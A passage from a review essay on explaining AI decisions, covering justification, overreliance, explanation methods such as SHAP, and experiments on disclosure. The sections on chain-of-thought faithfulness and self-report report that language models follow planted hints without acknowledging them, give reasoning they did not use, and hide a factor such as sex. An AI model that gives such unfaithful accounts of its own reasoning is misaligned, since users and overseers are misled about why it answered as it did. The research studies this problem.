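The paracetamol example is close to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) explains the theory with two bird-watchers, a novice and an expert, who both believe they are looking at a pink-spotted flycatcher. Both are right, but the novice is guessing. The expert's belief is justified because her way of recognising birds usually works, even though she cannot fully describe it. A belief based on an image classifier with a good record could be justified in the same way. Smart and colleagues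 think that most people who rely on machine learning are already reliabilists about it without realising.

A process can be reliable in one setting and useless in another. Dragonflies find water by the polarised light it reflects, but oil polarises light more strongly, so they also land in pools of oil and get stuck. Smart and colleagues therefore want developers to keep checking that a model still suits the people it serves.

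Smart and colleagues also argue that reliability is not enough when an output helps decide what happens to a person. Moral justification requires that the person can contest the decision, that new facts can overturn it, and that someone is accountable for it. If a prisoner has a high risk score, the model cannot take into account circumstances for which it has no input. The score reflects how often similar prisoners were arrested again and gives no reason why this one would be. Human judges also generalise from earlier cases, but they can consider new facts. Smart and colleagues propose surrounding the model with human procedures, which they call a moral "wrapper". They do not ask for an account of how the model works internally, so they could accept an opaque model as long as people can overrule it and actually do.

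### Accurate systems and worse decisions

In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) points out that even if only outcomes matter, an accurate AI system does not guarantee accurate decisions by the people who use it. Buijsman is replying to philosophers who think that a sufficiently accurate system needs no explanation. One of them, Alex London, warns that choosing explainable but less accurate systems could leave diseases undiagnosed.

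He cites an experiment in which Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system put in less time and effort than those with a 75% accurate one, and did worse. People can also rely on a system too little. When Schemmer and colleagues asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with a system that was 86% accurate, participants kept their own answer 72% of the time when the system disagreed with them, and were no more accurate than people who had no help.

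Explanations would not necessarily solve this. Buijsman admits that showing people which inputs mattered most has made little or no difference in most studies. He argues that these methods failed to explain the system to participants, because they got no better at predicting its outputs either. In a few experiments, explanations designed to make an answer easy to check did reduce overreliance. Those results may support the defenders of justification as much as they support him, because people can check an answer without knowing how the system found it.

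Buijsman's point about correcting mistakes is stronger. People can accept all the facts behind a decision and still dispute the reasoning, but only if they know what the reasoning was. Developers who want to stop an error from recurring also need to know its cause. Even if explanations never improved outcomes, he thinks people should be able to speak up for their own interests when a decision affects them, which is hard without knowing its basis.

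Nobody can yet fully explain the most capable systems, so a strict demand for explanation would keep them out of high-stakes work altogether. Buijsman proposes to change their role so that people can explain the final decision without explaining the system. He gives three examples:

- In the care of patients who may have sepsis, a system suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would help to tell them apart. Doctors base the diagnosis on the test results, which they know how to interpret.
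- In breast-cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI system examine each patient's images independently. If either raises a concern, the patient has further tests.
- At a health insurer, a system approves the claims that it scores highly. Employees assess the rest without any AI recommendation, so a person can explain every refusal.

A skin-lesion app could follow this pattern by deciding only who should see a dermatologist, who would then make and explain the diagnosis. This works for people whose spots the app flags, but not for someone whose melanoma it classifies as harmless, because no dermatologist would look at it. The insurer avoids this problem because people have no reason to appeal when their claims are paid, and the screening programme avoids it because a radiologist sees every patient's images.

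### Whether people meet the same standard

Defenders of opaque systems often reply that people are just as opaque. In an experiment by Johansson and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two faces in photographs. The experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had picked it. Most didn't notice and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made. If people often make up their reasons afterwards, and courts and employers accept those reasons, demanding more of a machine looks like a double standard.

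Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, accepts that people invent reasons but thinks the comparison ignores what they do next. Someone who gives a reason commits to acting on it. When participants saw the same faces later, they kept choosing the one they had defended. In a similar experiment on political opinions, many participants still held the switched opinion a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it. A recruiter who says she rejected a candidate for lack of experience will face criticism if she then hires someone equally inexperienced, so she has a motive to follow that reason in future decisions, even if it was not the real reason for this one. By contrast, a separate program that explains a model's outputs does not change how the model decides.

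There is less evidence that people later act on the reasons they give than that they invent those reasons. Peters infers that people do act on them partly from how rarely they accuse each other of inconsistency, but outsiders can hardly notice inconsistency in decisions they never see. He also knows of no study that compares how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions. The contrast between people and machines also depends on how developers build the system. The checklist classifier by Chanda and colleagues reaches each diagnosis through the reasons it displays. A bank could also promise to honour the threshold stated in its refusal letters, whatever its software had computed.

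People demand more transparency from algorithms than from humans. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) measured this demand on a seven-point scale in *The Human Black-Box*, which reports three experiments with about 200 online participants each. When the task was assessing a defendant's risk of reoffending, the average demand was 5.8 for an algorithm and 5.2 for a judge. The figures were 5.7 and 4.7 for screening job interviews, and 5.8 and 5.4 for reading medical scans.

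Bonezzi and colleagues attribute the difference to people's illusion that they understand how other humans decide, which comes from projecting their own thinking onto them. In a further experiment, participants rated their understanding of how a radiologist diagnoses arthritis from scans at 4.2 out of 7, and of how an algorithm does it at 3.2. After trying to write out the process in detail, they lowered their ratings to 3.1 and 2.7. Other participants, who first had to list ways they differed from the radiologist or the algorithm, claimed to understand the radiologist (3.3) no better than the algorithm (3.5).

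If people only imagine that they understand judges and radiologists, that is as good a reason to demand more explanation from humans as to demand less from machines. The questions in the demand experiments were also about which information the decision-maker had considered and how it had weighted that information, which amounts to asking for the internal account. Participants were not offered a good justification instead, so the experiments don't show whether they would have accepted one.

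### Reasons that predict behaviour

Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, thinks explaining a machine's decisions in terms of beliefs and goals, as people explain their own to each other, is often good enough. Unlike those who defend justification alone, he requires the explanation to track what the system does.

Zerilli builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting something by treating it as a rational agent. People predict a chess program's next move by assuming that it "wants" to win and "knows" the rules, and then working out which moves are best. This is far easier than calculating the flow of electrons. Zerilli means that something in the system plays the part that a belief would play in predicting a person, not that machines literally have beliefs.

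An explanation that gives a system's reasons must be short enough for the person affected to understand. It must also let them predict what the system would do with other inputs, much better than chance and at least as well as people's reasons predict their decisions. It can leave out almost everything else. If a network classifies a tumour as malignant, the explanation might be that it "believes" the tumour resembles others it learned to classify as malignant.

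In another of Zerilli's examples, a network distinguished wolves from huskies by whether the picture contained snow. The explanation "It believes that snow means wolf" is short, lets people predict the network's mistakes, and makes it obvious that the classifications are unjustified. A program designed only to defend each classification might have cited ears and muzzles instead.

People need a deeper explanation when a short one predicts the system's decisions badly, perhaps because many features matter equally and a brief list would leave most of them out. Engineers who want to repair or improve a system also need more detail. A reason can also be clear but baffling. One system linked asthma with recovery from pneumonia, probably because doctors treat asthmatics with pneumonia more aggressively. Anyone deciding whether to follow the system's advice needs to know this. Zerilli concedes that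 when nobody can explain a correlation, even a rich description of the system may not show whether its decision is justified.

An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well while citing a factor the model does not use. Suppose a model scores defendants by age and criminal record, which correlate with race in most data, and the explanation cites race. Zerilli calls this somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicts the scores. Peters describes an explanation that cites age when the model uses ethnicity. It would work for typical defendants but fail for those whose age and ethnicity do not follow the usual correlation. Those defendants have the most to gain from a correct explanation, and high average accuracy would hide these failures.

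### When an incomplete account becomes deceptive

Every explanation a person can read leaves something out, so incompleteness alone cannot make it deceptive. Babic and colleagues say only that the more a narrative misleads, the worse it is as a justification. Zerilli's condition and Baier's test of trust together suggest a more definite standard, which is whether users who learned what was left out would expect the system to behave differently or would stop relying on it as they do.

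Suppose a skin-lesion app reports that it flagged a spot because the spot is dark. This is true, but the pink tint of the photograph also raised the score. The explanation omits information the user needs to decide whether to take another picture in better light, and without it she may accept a wrong verdict.

Now suppose the app's explanation doesn't mention that it also uses freckles elsewhere on the arm, which make its verdicts more accurate. The user relies on the app no more than she should. But if she would delete it on learning about the freckles, her trust depends on her ignorance, and the omission fails Baier's test even though the app deserves her trust. Defenders of justification alone would probably still leave the freckles out, since they hold that the more irrationally people are likely to react to a fact, the more reason there is to withhold it. But then a developer who wants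 to keep a customer gets to decide which reactions are irrational. The developer could instead mention the freckles and explain why they matter.

A simplified explanation such as "The app mainly considers how dark the spot is" reduces an enormous calculation to one sentence. By Zerilli's standard, this is acceptable if it lets users predict that a darker spot would usually get a higher score. If the pattern does not hold for some kinds of skin or some cameras, an honest developer has to state those limits in words that the people affected would recognise as applying to them.

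A reason that played no part in the output is harder to defend. If the border of the spot had no influence, smoothing it in the photograph would leave the verdict unchanged, and "the app flagged this spot because its border is irregular" is false, however irregular the border is. Researchers have found that language models sometimes give such reasons for their own answers. Peters adds that people accept a doctor's reason partly because they assume she will act on it again, and that they will probably assume the same of a machine. He wants users to know that this assumption about machines is wrong, although he accepts that telling them could reduce their trust in highly accurate systems.

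The developer could keep the reason and drop the claim about its role in the verdict: "The app flagged this spot. Its border is also irregular, which doctors regard as a warning sign." Both sentences may be true and can still mislead, depending on why the app mentioned the border. A program told only to explain the verdict, like GPT-4V in the study by Xu and colleagues, will tend to list signs of melanoma when the verdict is melanoma and signs of a harmless mole when the verdict is harmless. A patient who mistakes the list for an independent assessment of her skin is counting the same verdict twice.

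## Formal models and tests of what a system can truthfully say about itself

A developer can disclose an account of how a system works internally only if someone has such an account and can explain it so that the user understands. Either condition can fail even when everyone involved is honest.

### Explanation as a search against the clock

*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) presents a formal model of how an explanation can fail when time runs out before the explainer finds a good starting point, even though one exists. For example, an engineer might have to explain a random forest, a program in which many decision trees vote on the answer, to a doctor. The engineer could start with the doctor's own habit of seeking second opinions, but may not think of it before the meeting ends.

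In the model, each person has a network of linked concepts. To explain a new concept, the explainer must find one that both people have, then lead the listener from it to the new one along the links in her own network. She cannot see the listener's network, so she tries one concept after another. Suppose she has N_R concepts, including the one she wants to explain, and the listener shares N_K of them. In the simplest version, all her concepts are linked to each other, so she can try them in any order. If her earlier attempts have failed, attempt *t* succeeds with probability N_K / (N_R − t). On average, she needs N_R / (N_K + 1) attempts.

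Suppose the engineer has ten concepts, the random forest and nine others, and the doctor shares two of the nine. The engineer would need 10/3, or about 3.3, attempts on average. But neither of them knows how many they share, and at the start they think any number from none to nine is equally likely. Each failure lowers their estimated chance of success, which is 1/2 at the first attempt, 1/3 at the second, and 1/(t + 1) at attempt *t*. Suppose also that a successful explanation is worth 12 minutes of their time and each attempt takes two and a half minutes.

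| Attempt | Chance of success, as they estimate it | Expected benefit | Real chance that all attempts so far have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 6 minutes | 78% |
| 2 | 1/3 | 4 minutes | 58% |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3 minutes | 42% |
| 4 | 1/5 | 2.4 minutes | they stop before this attempt |

They give up before a fourth attempt because it would take more effort than they expect it to be worth. The explanation fails in 42% of such conversations, even though two suitable concepts are available and both people want it to succeed.

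People who are confident they share a certain amount will keep trying to explain for longer. Truong and colleagues simulated a network of 300 concepts in which the explainer expected to share ten with the listener. When she was fairly sure of that number, the expected benefit of another attempt rose at first, because each failure left fewer concepts to try. When she was less sure, it fell from the start.

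The model makes explanation easier than it really is by assuming that the listener accepts any chain of links, however long, and that the explainer can put everything she knows into words. Its result also depends on assuming that the explainer cannot see what the listener knows and that a failed attempt gives her no clue about what to try next. But real listeners do give clues. If a doctor asks "Is it like consulting several colleagues?", the explainer can stop searching, because she now knows which comparison to use. A chatbot can also ask users what they already know. So the model shows that explanation can fail between honest and capable people, but not how often it does.

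Truong and colleagues also conclude that the more a system knows, the harder its outputs are to explain. That holds if the number of shared concepts stays the same. With 100 concepts and two shared, the average search takes 33 attempts, but if the number shared grows in proportion, to 20, it takes fewer than five. A language model trained on an enormous range of human writing may share more concepts with a doctor than the engineer does.

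The title is also stronger than the model supports. A doctor who gets no explanation can reject the output or check the system's record, which Truong and colleagues recommend building up. They define explanation as giving reasons to accept a proposition, which is closer to justification than to an account of the system's internal workings. The reasons are true only because the model assumes an honest explainer. Without that assumption, finding an explanation becomes easy, since anyone can make up a link to something familiar. Truong and colleagues worry that language models will win trust with such explanations, and that people will then ask for fewer real ones.

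### True explanations that are easy to misread

An explanation can also be true and still mislead nearly everyone who reads it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) shows this for two of the most common explanation methods.

A counterfactual explanation describes a similar case that would have had a different result. Suppose a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account and tells her that she would have got it with $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. She assumes that the advice will still hold at that age, and that having more than $14,000 would do no harm. With a complicated model, such as a random forest, both assumptions can be false. The bank's statement would still be correct, because it only covers a 32-year-old with exactly $14,000.

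The other method, SHAP, divides a prediction among the model's inputs. It starts from the average prediction and adds a contribution Φ for each of the *d* inputs:

f(x) = average prediction + Φ₁(x) + … + Φ_d(x)

SHAP calculates the contribution of age by averaging how much revealing the age changes the expected prediction, over every order in which the inputs could be revealed.

An invented example shows how this can go wrong. A model predicts heart disease from age and whether exercise causes chest pain (angina). For patients without angina, it predicts a risk of 10% at age 43 and 60% at age 53. For patients with angina, it predicts 70% at 43 and 60% at 53. If the four kinds of patient are equally common, the average prediction is 50%. For a 43-year-old woman with angina, revealing her age first lowers the expected risk from 50% to 40%, while revealing her age after her angina raises it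 from 65% to 70%. The average of these two changes, −10 and +5 percentage points, is −2.5.

| Patient | Average prediction | Contribution of age | Contribution of angina | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43, with angina | 50% | −2.5 | +22.5 | 70% |
| 53, with angina | 50% | +2.5 | +7.5 | 60% |

The model would rate this patient as a lower risk if she were older. The contribution of age would rise from −2.5 to +2.5, but the contribution of angina also depends on her age, and it would fall by 15 points. A doctor who sees the contribution of age rise will naturally conclude that her predicted risk would rise too. Günther and colleagues found a patient like this in a real heart-disease dataset. The plot of SHAP values against age sloped upwards, but the predicted risk fell when they raised only the patient's age.

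The doctor's reading is safe only if the model is additive, meaning that each input has a separate effect on the prediction, and few complex models are additive. SHAP values can also be unstable. In another example, patients of almost the same age, and similar in other ways, had age contributions with opposite signs, so one patient's value was a poor guide to another's.

Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it reveals something about how the model behaves. They prove that a counterfactual is uninformative if it stops working after any slight change to either the suggested case or the applicant's own. It becomes informative once the provider also gives a region within which it holds, and a similar result applies to SHAP values. The provider can find such a region because it can run the model on as many nearby cases as it likes, which a user usually cannot do.

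They propose an "explanation card", on which the provider states which conclusions are safe. In one example, a simple model trained on German credit data rejects an applicant, who is advised to save 100 Deutschmarks. The card adds that saving more would also work, provided the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing and other credits make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might. For the doctor's card, the provider takes the 50 most similar patients, changes the age of each, and draws the largest and smallest effects on the prediction as a band around the SHAP plot. If the band is very wide, the doctor should not use the plot to judge how age affects the prediction.

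Anyone with access to the model can test every statement on such a card. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether users understand the cards, and the loan card replaces a two-sentence letter with four paragraphs. Sometimes the card can contain only a warning that an explanation is useless.

Cards also don't prevent a provider from choosing a convenient explanation. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) imagine a bank that tells a woman she would have got a loan if she had earned more, been in her job ten years longer and asked for much less. The bank deliberately doesn't tell her that she would also have got it if she were a man. A card could correctly describe the first explanation as stable and leave out the second.

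### Hints that models do not mention

Language models can produce an explanation of their own in ordinary words, and many also write a reasoning trace before they answer. To test whether that text is faithful, researchers plant a known cause and see whether the model mentions it:

1. They ask a multiple-choice question and note the model's answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key.
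3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. They check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The third step gives them good grounds for thinking that the hint caused the answer, which is rarely possible with an ordinary question.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in anywhere from 39.7% of cases (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). The models acknowledged a professor's opinion in 53.9% of cases, but an appeal to consistency with an earlier answer in only 35.5%. A model's family and training predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did.

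The same six kinds of hint came from a 2025 study at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful traces were longer than the faithful ones, so a long trace is not evidence of candour. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised these acknowledgement rates only modestly before they levelled off.

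These percentages depend heavily on the scoring method. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 switched answers in three ways. A search for set phrases counted 74.4% as faithful. Adding a panel of language models to judge the remaining cases raised the figure to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, applying a stricter test of whether the trace treated the hint as a reason for the answer, counted 69.7%. The gap between the panel method and the stricter test was widest when the hint was the professor's opinion, at 97.3% and 53.9% respectively. Many traces evidently mention the professor and then argue for the answer on other grounds. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by the panel method and seventh by the stricter test.

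It would therefore be a mistake to compare Anthropic's 39% for DeepSeek-R1 with the 74.8% from Young's strict judge, especially as the prompts and model versions also differed. But even the most lenient method found no acknowledgement in 17% of cases.

Users often read only the final answer or a reasoning summary. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), when a model followed a hint, its trace contained words related to the hint but its answer did not in 55.4% of cases. Both contained such words in 32.4% of cases, and neither did in 11.8%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, none of the 819 answers contained them. Keyword matching is a crude measure, because words such as "source" or "evaluation" can occur for other reasons, and a long trace has more room for them than a short answer. All three of Young's papers use the same runs, from February and March 2026, so they do not confirm one another.

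In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue against the test because a trace that leaves out the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, since no short text can list everything that influenced an answer. On three small models, the test classed at least 80% of traces as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava then replaced many of those traces with three dots. In many settings this changed the answer more than 20% of the time, so some of the reasoning had affected the answer even though it never mentioned the hint.

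They also asked each question many times. When the hint came from a professor, one model mentioned the professor in at least one of 16 attempts on about 90% of questions, while the other two did so on fewer than half. When the hint was hidden in metadata or in a pattern of black squares, extra attempts hardly increased how often any of the models mentioned it, so brevity alone cannot explain those omissions.

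However, a user normally sees only one trace, and an incomplete trace can mislead her. If a chatbot agrees with a doctor's tentative diagnosis because she suggested it, but lists only medical reasons, the doctor may mistake its answer for an independent second opinion.

### Explanations that help to predict behaviour

The hint test is designed to find failures of faithfulness, whereas Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tried to measure how much true information a model's explanations contain. Their standard, which resembles Zerilli's, is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

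They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, short descriptions of people and asked, for example, whether a patient had heart disease. A second language model saw the answer and had to predict what the first would answer about another person who differed in one or two respects. It did this once without the first model's explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

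(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 85% removes a quarter of the errors and scores 25%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Explanations that other models wrote for the same answers helped less, even when those models were stronger. So a model's explanation of its own answer carries some information that another model's explanation lacks.

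But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It chose not to swerve, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, so that swerving would kill the men and save the women, it chose to swerve.

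Anyone reading the first explanation would think the sex of the victims had played no part. Mayne and colleagues do not think models generally hide bias in this way. When they asked models to guess people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the two people differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age. The researchers suspect the main problem is that models have trouble explaining how they use the most relevant facts.

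The predictors in these tests were language models, so the scores show that the explanations contain the information, but not whether a patient or a loan applicant would notice it.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

In a few simple cases, researchers have gone beyond prediction tests, which treat the model as a closed box, and compared the model's internal computation with its own description of it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes one such case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, it uses two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, and the other works out the last digit, 5, from 6 + 9. Together they give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1.

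Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing the sums. This is one reason to examine a system's training as well as its descriptions of itself.

The model's description justifies the answer very well, since any reader can follow the steps and confirm that it is 95, but it is false as an account of what the model did internally. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants the right answer, but it misleads someone who wants to know where the model is likely to make mistakes. A child who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85. The model might also get 85, but because its rough estimate was off, and practising carrying would not fix that.

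Other models also seem to add numbers in unfamiliar ways. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a circuit of 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that represents numbers as positions on several circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Each circle alone leaves the answer ambiguous, so the circuit combines them to determine it. A faithful account of this method would mean little to most users.

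Claude's written reasoning sometimes describes its calculation accurately. When it worked out the square root of 0.64, Anthropic could see it computing the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, as its reasoning stated. But when it had to find the cosine of a large number, it reported a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and produced steps that would lead there. The written reasoning can look equally convincing in all these cases. Anthropic's tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation and may introduce distortions, and a person needs several hours to analyze a prompt of a few dozen words.

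A model that writes out its steps before answering, however, can use what it has written. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied this in Olmo-3-7B, a model for which every stage of training is public. Blocking the fully trained version's access to its own statements about carrying changed its later predictions more than blocking its access to randomly chosen statements. Reasoning written by this version also helped versions from earlier in training answer correctly. "I carried the 1" can therefore describe a real step if the model wrote the step down first.

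What happens inside the model is harder to establish. Simple classifiers could detect from its internal values whether a sum involved a carry. But when Dalton altered those values as if the carry had changed, the answer changed to match in at most 12.5% of 64 test cases with one method and in none with another. Finding information inside a model does not prove that the model uses it, so even researchers with full access can give a wrong account of its internal workings.

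### Whether models can inspect themselves

Mayne and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of self-knowledge. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets a stricter standard for introspection. The model's report must depend on internal states that nobody could work out from the input alone. The model must also represent those states as its own, not merely react to them as a smoke alarm reacts to smoke.

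Singh and colleagues re-examined two kinds of experiment that seemed to show introspection. In one, researchers had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's internal values, and the model learned from examples to predict the group. A simple classifier that saw only the input did at least as well, so the model need not have used its internal values. In the other, researchers at Anthropic had inserted a concept into a Claude model's internal values, and the model could sometimes detect it. Singh and colleagues could not test that model, but they tested four open ones and added a condition in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. The models often reported tampering in that condition too. They seemed to detect that something was unusual without being able to identify what kind of thing it was.

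Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, but they do not rule it out. Their view is compatible with the prediction results. The same training shaped both a model's explanations and its behaviour, which might be why its explanations fit its behaviour better than an outsider's, even if the model inspects nothing.

If models could signal which of their self-reports are reliable, users could ignore the rest, but so far the signals are weak. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tested what eight open models could report about changes to their own computation, and found that stated confidence predicted whether a report was correct in only two of them. In the better of the two, a correct report had higher confidence than an incorrect one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

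In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), models rated their feeling of knowing an answer from 0 to 100, and the ratings predicted failure no better than chance. Classifiers that read the models' internal values did better. But other models' failure rate on the same question predicted failure better still, so the classifiers may have been detecting hard questions rather than any self-knowledge in the model.

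A fluent explanation doesn't show that a model is reliable either. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes an experiment in which six leading models judged the age of a text's author, then learned the truth and had to explain their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 wrote the most self-critical explanations, often naming stereotyping as the cause of its mistakes. When it judged texts in separate sessions, it had the lowest accuracy of the six and the highest confidence. The study measured self-criticism by counting words, and this finding concerns only one model, but a user who read only the explanations would probably have trusted the wrong model.

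A fluent self-description therefore needs checking before anyone treats it as disclosure or as a justification. Someone has to test it against the model's behaviour or internal workings, as the hint experiments and the addition study did, to find out whether it describes how the model reached its answer. Checking it as a justification means comparing its claims with the sum, the patient or the loan file, which users can sometimes do without help. A developer who displays such text under the heading "How I reached this answer" is making the first kind of claim, which users can almost never check.

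## Experiments on how much to disclose

A developer who has an accurate explanation of how a system works must still decide how much to disclose. The common advice is to disclose a moderate amount, because too little leaves users suspicious and too much confuses them. Researchers who give this advice often cite one small experiment about grades.

### One grade, three messages

Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) describes the dispute in a large university class that led to the experiment. Each teaching assistant had marked all the homework of some of the students, and students with harsh markers were upset. They calmed down when the instructor promised to adjust the grades statistically, but were upset again when the instructor announced the original grades along with the adjusted ones.

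Kizilcec recreated these three stages in an online course. The 103 learners in the experiment wrote an essay, graded it themselves, and then received a grade that an algorithm had calculated from their classmates' marks. Each learner saw one of three messages, chosen at random:

- Low transparency (39 learners): the grade, with a statement that it came from their peers.
- Medium transparency (34 learners): the grade, with a short explanation that the system had adjusted it for the peers' bias and accuracy, using "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades".
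- High transparency (30 learners): the same explanation, plus the peers' raw marks and the adjustments to them.

The learners then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. The trust index is the average of these four ratings, on a scale from 0 to 6. In the table, "disappointed" learners are those who had given themselves over two points more than they received.

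| Transparency | Trust of disappointed learners | Trust of other learners | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.02 | 4.18 | 1.16 |
| Medium | 3.72 | 3.70 | −0.02 |
| High | 2.77 | 3.89 | 1.12 |

Disappointed learners trusted the system most when they saw the medium message, and Kizilcec concluded that the right amount of transparency is "not too little and not too much".

The evidence for this is weak. Across all learners, the message made no detectable difference to trust. The gap between disappointed learners and the rest did depend on the message, but Kizilcec never directly compared disappointed learners who saw the medium message with those who saw the high one. With the medium message, disappointed learners scored 0.70 higher than with the low one and the others scored 0.48 lower, so both changes narrowed the gap. The six groups in the table averaged only 17 people, so chance could account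 for much of either difference.

The messages also gave different kinds of information. The medium message justified the adjustment as well as describing it, by presenting it as a correction for harsh or careless markers, and Kizilcec thinks this wording may have been necessary. The high message added raw marks and adjustments but didn't explain any further how the algorithm worked. From these figures, a disappointed learner could see, for example, that two classmates had given her more than her final grade. The experiment therefore can't show that people react badly to learning more about a mechanism.

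One of the four questions in the trust index was about understanding, so a clear message could raise the score without making anyone more willing to rely on the system. All three groups also had the same algorithm. Earlier researchers had found that such adjustments made peer grades about 30% more accurate, so learners had some reason to trust it. But they might have trusted a bad algorithm just as much if they had read the same praise for it.

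Kizilcec asked other researchers to replicate the results. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment directly, but several teams have tested parts of the claim on other systems.

### Systems that surprise their users

The closest test is *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?* (Sun, Liao and colleagues, 2026), in which 227 single Americans used a fictitious dating site. The site told them it normally picked five top matches for each user, then showed them two, five or ten. They could ask for more information before they rated their trust in the system.

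According to *To explain or not?*, Penn State's summary of the study, people who got the promised five matches trusted the site without an explanation. A simple explanation increased trust among those who got ten, while those who got two needed a more detailed one. As in the grading experiment, an explanation mattered most to people whose expectations the system had not met. But in that experiment, more detail seemed to put off the disappointed students. Perhaps users who got only two matches want to know why, and a detailed explanation tells them, while a list of raw marks mainly gives a student new grounds for complaint.

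Detail can also lower the confidence of people who were satisfied. Springer and Whittaker studied this in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (2018) with the E-meter, a program that estimates how positive or negative a piece of writing is. It has a list of 600 words, each with a positive or negative weight, and adds up the weights of the listed words in the text. One version showed only a dial for the whole text. The other also coloured each word according to its weight, which disclosed nearly everything about how the program worked.

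In the main experiment, 41 people wrote about a recent emotional experience and rated the E-meter's accuracy. Springer and Whittaker also measured the mismatch *m*, the difference between how positive people thought their text was and how positive they thought the E-meter had judged it to be. Their statistical model of the ratings was:

perceived accuracy = 6.99 − 1.74*m* − 1.41*w* + 1.06*mw*

Here *w* is 1 for people who saw the coloured words and 0 for those who saw only the dial. When there was no mismatch, the colours lowered perceived accuracy by 1.41 points. They raised it only when the mismatch was more than about 1.3 points (1.41 divided by 1.06). The 1.3-point threshold is a very rough estimate because the groups had only 18 and 23 people.

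The satisfied users lost confidence because the colours exposed mistakes. One participant had written "I was not thrilled" and saw that the E-meter counted "thrilled" as very positive. The loss of confidence was at least partly justified, because the program ignores context and its estimates are off by an average of 16 points out of 100. In interviews with 12 students, however, some also objected that the program treated the word "I" as slightly negative. That word is a useful clue, as freckles are for some skin-lesion classifiers, because people who are depressed or in a low mood use "I" more often.

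In *Progressive Disclosure* (2018), the same researchers let 74 people try both versions. Beforehand, participants expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate. Afterwards, half preferred it, and trust did not differ between the versions. Among those who preferred the dial, some found the colours distracting, and 24% said they liked the dial because it considered the whole text and not just single words. Both versions used the same word list, so the missing detail had led these participants to credit the program with an ability it did not have.

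Springer and Whittaker recommend progressive disclosure, in which users first see a simple display that hides possible errors and can then ask for more detail. This would suit the dating-site users, who wanted explanations only when something surprised them. It is less suitable for correcting undeserved trust, because people who wrongly believe that a program understands context are satisfied with it and have little reason to ask for the detail that would show they are wrong.

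### Good advice from a simple method

In *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021) found that a short, clear explanation did more harm than a long technical one, which suggests that too much detail is not the main danger. They asked 509 online participants to forecast demand for ten products, using charts of demand over the previous ten periods, and paid them more for better forecasts. Participants then saw an algorithm's forecasts and could change their own.

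All participants saw the same advice but learned different things about its source. One group learned only that an algorithm had produced it. Another learned that the algorithm averaged the ten periods. A third read how a neural network works and received all the calculations needed to reproduce its forecasts. Both methods were real and gave identical forecasts for these products.

The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

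weight on advice = (first forecast − final forecast) / (first forecast − advice)

Someone who first forecasts 800, sees advice of 1,000 and settles on 900 has given the advice a weight of 50%.

| What participants learned about the method | Self-rated understanding (1–7) | Weight on advice | Average error of final forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.65 | 49.3% | 111 units |
| It averages past demand | 6.36 | 36.5% | 135 units |
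| It is a neural network, with calculations | 4.64 | 55.6% | 107 units |

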